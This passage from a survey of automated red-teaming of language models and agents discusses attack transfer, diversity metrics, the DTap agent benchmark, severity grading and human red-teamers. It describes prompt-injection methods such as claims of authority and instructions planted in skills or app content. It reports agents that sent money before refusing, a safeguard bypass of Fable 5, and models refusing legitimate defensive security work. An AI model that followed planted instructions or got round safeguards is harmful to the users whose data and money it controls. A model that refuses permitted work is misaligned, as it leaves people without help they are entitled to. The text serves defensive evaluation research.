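A developer might argue that repetition matters less because attacks found on one model often work on others. An attack that works on many models exploits a real weakness, regardless of which model it was trained on. *David vs. Goliath* (Kachman, 2026) gives evidence of such transfer. Its attacker, Slingshot, learned to talk an agent into using its tools in prohibited ways. On difficult held-out tasks, Slingshot succeeded 67.0% of the time against a Qwen2.5 model. With no further training, it succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection.

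CtH also transferred to Qwen3.6-35B, which it never trained on. It succeeded on 42.6% of scenarios at the first attempt, four times the rate of AgentDojo's fixed injection. AutoRISE's prompts worked on held-out models from several companies. Overfitting to a target is therefore not inevitable, although OpenAI found that attacks on one defender often failed against eight others.

An attacker can rely on one technique and still transfer well, because the same trick can work on many models. Slingshot and CtH both transferred well with repetitive attacks. Slingshot's attacks converged on short patterns that resemble instructions. Over 99% of CtH's successful injections included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent had an obligation to act.

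A single transferable attack is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a model can be broken. A developer collecting training data also needs varied attacks, because a model that has learned to resist claims of authority may still be vulnerable to other kinds.

### Why measures of variety disagree

Researchers can compare attacks by their wording, the distance between their embeddings or the techniques they use. The invented cases below show how these three comparisons can give different results.

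| Change to an injection | By wording | By embedding | By technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant text | Different | Somewhat different | Same |
| Keep the claim of authority but move it from a bank transfer to a hotel booking | Different | Far apart | Same |
| Keep most of the sentence but claim that the task is finished instead of claiming authority | Similar | Close | Different |

An attacker can most easily satisfy a measure that compares wording, as RL-Hammer did. Embeddings are less sensitive to exact words, but they still mostly compare what two texts are about. Damianakis and Psounis therefore removed the attacker's goal from each injection before computing its embedding. They also compared the attackers' successes against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo by technique.

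| Attacker | Techniques used, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes | Average difference between two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 31 | 22.9 | 0.75 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.60 |
| CtH | 21 | 16.5 | 0.33 |

The first column favors attackers with many successes, because they have more chances to include a rare technique. The second corrects for this by comparing the same number of successes for each attacker, and most of AutoPI's lead over PIMiner disappears. A count of techniques also doesn't reflect how often each one appears. CtH looks nearly as varied as PIMiner in the first column, even though almost all its successes include a claim of authority.

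The last column accounts for such sharing. If one attack uses the set of techniques A and another uses B, their difference is

1 − (techniques in both A and B) / (techniques in either A or B)

If one attack combines authority with urgency and another combines authority with flattery, they share one of three techniques, so their difference is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. This measure gives higher scores to attacks that use few techniques, because small sets overlap less. That favors AutoPI, whose injections are simpler than its rivals'.

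Measuring variety with embeddings changed the order. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's successful attacks were as varied as AutoPI's under one embedding model and more varied under another. When Damianakis and Psounis excluded the scenarios that AgentDojo's fixed injection could break, AutoPI's were the most varied under both models. AutoPI tries that injection first and stops if it works, so it had used the same text in all of the excluded scenarios.

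On IPI Arena, where each attacker had few successes, even the ranking by number of techniques reversed. Samples of eight successes contained an average of 16.9 different techniques for PIMiner, 13.5 for CtH and 8.8 for AutoPI. Each PIMiner injection combined about five techniques, so a few injections could cover many techniques. A comparison of variety therefore needs to state the number of successes as well as the measure used.

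To count techniques, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each injection three times and kept the labels that appeared in at least two of the three passes. The model's safety filter blocked some of the requests, so the AgentDojo count omits 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of CtH's. The coverage reported for both may therefore be slightly too low.

He and colleagues avoid a fixed list of techniques. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and the system turns the description into an embedding, x. It then learns a small set of basic strategies, V, so that a few of them combine to approximate each attack:

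x ≈ V × z

Most entries in z are zero, and the nonzero ones show which basic strategies the attack uses. A judge scores from 1 to 5 how fully those strategies explain the attack, and the attacker gets a larger diversity reward when they explain less of it. This method can reward a technique that no published taxonomy lists. But each system learns its own set of strategies, so scores from two systems can't be compared unless both use the same reference set.

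## What the tests leave out

Zhou and colleagues define AutoRedTeamer's target as a function from text to text and its judge as a function that returns 0 or 1. The harms come from published lists, and the target in the main experiments is a model without filters or tools. Most of the systems described so far share at least some of these limits, which keep experiments cheap and repeatable. But many people use AI through products that have filters, or through agents that can read their email and move their money.

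### Text and listed harms

A text-only test can't show whether a model will obey an instruction hidden in an image. Zhou and colleagues left out the HarmBench goals that come with an image. Newer work covers images. OpenRT ran attacks on ten models that accept image input, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* includes a case in which an image leads an agent to leak saved passwords.

A fixed list of harms leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. Casper and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling a model's outputs before defining harm, and NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker accepts any goal someone can describe.

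Lists built for chatbots also concentrate on harmful content, which may be what current models resist best. In DTap's tests, agents were relatively good at refusing requests for sexual content and help with weapons. They were more vulnerable to data theft and misuse of access rights, where each step can look like ordinary office work. A benchmark that mainly requests harmful content would make these agents look safer than they are.

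### Filters and monitoring

The three published defences described earlier cut AutoRedTeamer's success rate from 82% to between 39% and 74%, which gives some idea of how much defences can change results obtained on a bare model. Simpler attacks lost a larger share of their successes. With RPO, the strongest of the three defences, the encoding attack's success rate fell from 39% to 12% and a few-shot attack's from 42% to 5%. Two of the researchers who developed AutoRedTeamer had also developed RPO, so they probably knew how to use it well.

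All three defences change the prompt or add text to it. A commercial product usually has further layers of defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that check requests and answers for dangerous cybersecurity work and block what they catch. It also lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring among the model's safeguards.

Suppose an attack succeeds against the bare model on a share a of goals, and a filter stops a share f of those successes. The product's rate is then

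a × (1 − f)

If 82% of today's attacks succeed against the model alone and a filter stops 95% of those, about 4% succeed against the whole product. But the same filter may stop far fewer attacks from an attacker that has practised against the whole product.

Account monitoring can lower the success rate by limiting how long an attacker can keep trying. In the earlier example of an attack with a 5% chance per attempt, closing the account after ten attempts instead of 50 would cut the success rate from 92% to 40%. Most experiments let the attacker use all its allotted attempts, so their results don't reflect this effect. However, monitoring may not stop an attacker before the first success.

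A product can also be easier to attack than the model inside it. Tools, stored files and web access give an attacker more places to plant instructions, and they let a successful attack do more damage.

### Agents and the state of an application

DTap, released in May 2026, is a set of more than 50 simulated applications, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. An agent uses them through the same kinds of tools it would have in real use, and the software can reset the applications to a chosen starting point. Three of AutoRedTeamer's authors worked on DTap.

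Each attack has its own judge, a short program that inspects the applications after the agent finishes. For an unauthorised payment, the program checks whether a payout went to the attacker's account, whether the amount was right and whether the transfer was complete. A payout that is still pending counts only as a partial success. The attacker can use this feedback, but the published attack success rate counts only full successes.

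Judging the state of the application catches failures that a text judge would miss. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out the harmful action first and refused afterwards, so a judge that read only the final reply could have recorded a refusal even though the agent had already sent the money.

The platform's red-teaming agent, DTap-Red, takes a malicious goal and looks up what worked on similar goals. It then chooses whether to plant its attack in the user's message, a tool description, a packaged set of instructions called a skill, or the contents of an application. If the attack fails, a second judge reads the record and suggests a change. In the customer-relations domain, DTap-Red succeeded on about 37% of goals at the first iteration, more than 85% within three and nearly 100% after ten.

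Repetition alone can't explain the early part of that rise. If every attempt on a goal had the same chance of success as the first, three attempts could reach at most

1 − (1 − 0.37)³ = 75%

Differences in difficulty between goals would only lower this limit, so the later attempts must have been better than the first, presumably because of the feedback. The figure for ten iterations may be inflated, because the benchmark built with DTap-Red keeps only attacks that worked within ten iterations. If the curve covers only those goals, it had to end near 100%.

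The researchers then replayed the finished attacks on other agents. An indirect attack comes from a third party who plants the instruction, while a direct one comes from the user. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed with no attack present.

| Agent framework and model | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
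| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |

When the researchers gave agents the malicious goals as plain requests, almost all of them refused, so when agents did pursue those goals, the attacks were the cause. The paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack, but OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against indirect attacks.

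GPT-5.2 was 11 to 20 points more robust in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's framework. The researchers conclude that the software around a model often matters more than the model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DTap-Red developed the attacks against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, and they may work best there. Attacks developed in OpenClaw might narrow the gap. The result still shows that an attack success rate for GPT-5.2 means little unless readers know which software the model ran in.

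An attack's success also depends on where the instructions are planted. GPT-5.4 followed 83.3% of those planted in skills but only 22.2% of those planted in application content. The 83.3% figure is rough, because the different agents' rates for skills are consistent with a set of only 18 tests. Still, a test that uses only emails and web pages could miss an agent's weakest point.

### How serious a success is

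A verdict of 1 can mean that the model produced a paragraph of background or a working weapon. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI separates the two. Scale sells red teaming to AI developers, companies and governments, so the post is partly an advertisement, but readers can still judge the method itself.

Graders score the user's request before reading the answer, because the harmfulness of the answer affects how malicious the request looks. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives working code only has to find a target, while one who receives an explanation also has to write the code. Graders score the conversation as a whole, since three partial answers may add up to a complete tool.

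The two scores together give a severity of critical, high or medium. For example, a working vulnerability scanner is rated medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a victim. A judge given only the answer would rate both cases the same.

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. The weakest, an open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Each prompt was a single message, and a language model judged only whether the answer was harmful, yes or no. The published percentages therefore don't show how many of the harmful answers were critical, or whether the code in them worked. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing the model as a coding agent and having cybersecurity experts decide whether what it built is dangerous.

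Expert judgement matters because a language model can easily mistake confident, detailed code for code that works. An expert is also needed to estimate how much the answer adds to what an attacker already has. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should measure this directly, as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Such a study needs human participants and a comparison group, so it can't replace an automated test of thousands of prompts, but it would suit the few findings that look most serious.

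#### When refusal is the failure

A model that refuses every request, including legitimate ones, has an attack success rate of zero. In most subjects, people who ask for dangerous detail have little legitimate need for it, but in cybersecurity, defenders use the same tools as attackers. Oathout and colleagues write that most people who ask for such help are developers, students and defenders. Scale therefore counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Its testers write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

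The problem also appears outside specially written tests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), also published by Scale, used 2,390 real examples from a student cyber-defence competition and found that models refuse authorised defensive work when its wording resembles an attack.

Developers sometimes accept such refusals on purpose. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. A new classifier it trained to stop one reported bypass blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. Reporting only the block rate would make this look like a pure improvement.

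DTap partly addresses this by also scoring agents on ordinary tasks, which would reveal an agent that refuses normal work. But the researchers ran those tasks with no attack present, so an agent that abandons the user's task whenever it notices a planted instruction would score no worse on ordinary tasks or on resisting attacks.

### The case for human red-teamers

In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against agents. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. The rules require a person to drive each agent. Anthropic already uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, so it evidently thinks people still find things its tools miss.

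The best argument for human testers is that they can question the test itself, by noticing a harm that isn't on the list or a way into the product that the attacker wasn't permitted to use. In a red-teaming competition in late 2025, contestants were using fake reasoning against agents before OpenAI presented it as GPT‑Red's discovery. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the competition, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that people broke all 13 models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A few skilled people working on the hardest target may therefore produce more useful attacks than a large crowd working on easy ones.

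Automated systems also require a lot of human work. DTap took 17 experts about 16,000 hours in total, or roughly two and a half hours for each of its 6,682 tasks, and $120,000 in model calls. People wrote the malicious goals and the judges, and reviewed the attacks. Once that work is done, a developer can rerun the tests on every new model for little more than the cost of computing.

Evidence increasingly suggests that machines outperform people on tasks with a fixed goal and a result that a program can check. GPT‑Red did far better than the saved human attacks in OpenAI's comparison, though that comparison has the problems described earlier. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises a 2025 study with Stanford in which specialised AI agents outperformed most human professionals at penetration testing, the authorised hacking of computer networks. Hacking a network differs from making a language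 model misbehave, but patience and many attempts help with both.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan profits from both contests and automated tools, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage, but it has a reason to say that contests are still worth paying for.

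Developers would do best to leave repeated, well-defined searches to machines and use people to choose the goals, explore unfamiliar products and assess the worst findings. Human teams compare worst with machines at repetitive work such as rewording known jailbreaks.

### What a low success rate can show

Suppose an attacker fails on all 240 goals in a test. If the true success rate is r and the goals are a random sample, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^240. That chance drops to 5% when r is about

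3/240 = 1.25%

The test therefore can't rule out a true success rate of 1%. At that rate, 100,000 similar attacks on a product would produce 1,000 successes. Even this limit applies only to the attacker, kinds of goals and number of attempts tested.

More attempts can raise an attack's success rate sharply. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The form of the attack can matter as much. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and found that adding attacks over several turns changed which models looked safest.

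A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's lack of capability. In DTap's customer-relations domain, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 9.3% of the time, but the model completed only 4.2% of ordinary tasks there, so it may have been unable to finish what the attacker wanted. A more capable successor that responded to planted instructions in the same way would be more dangerous.

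An attack success rate can be low because most attempts are poor, not because the model is robust. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a 2025 contest in which people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. About 60,000 (3.3%) succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest data, and its success rate was close to 100% against every agent they tested. Real attackers can also copy the attacks that worked.

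A single confirmed failure can matter whatever the attack success rate. One success disproves a claim that a model will never do something, however many other attacks fail. If the successful input is easy to reuse, the average success rate over earlier attempts is a poor guide to the next attacker's chances. Thousands of correct refusals also can't offset a severe and irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous weapon design.

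A confirmed failure can still be minor. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and the model was offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

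Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can find it. A single dangerous enough output can raise the rating even if the jailbreak rarely works. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however reliable it is. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score at or near 0, so the company has an interest in other people adopting this scale. The basic idea is still sound, because you can't tell how much harm an attacker could do from the number of successful jailbreaks or from the fact that one exists.
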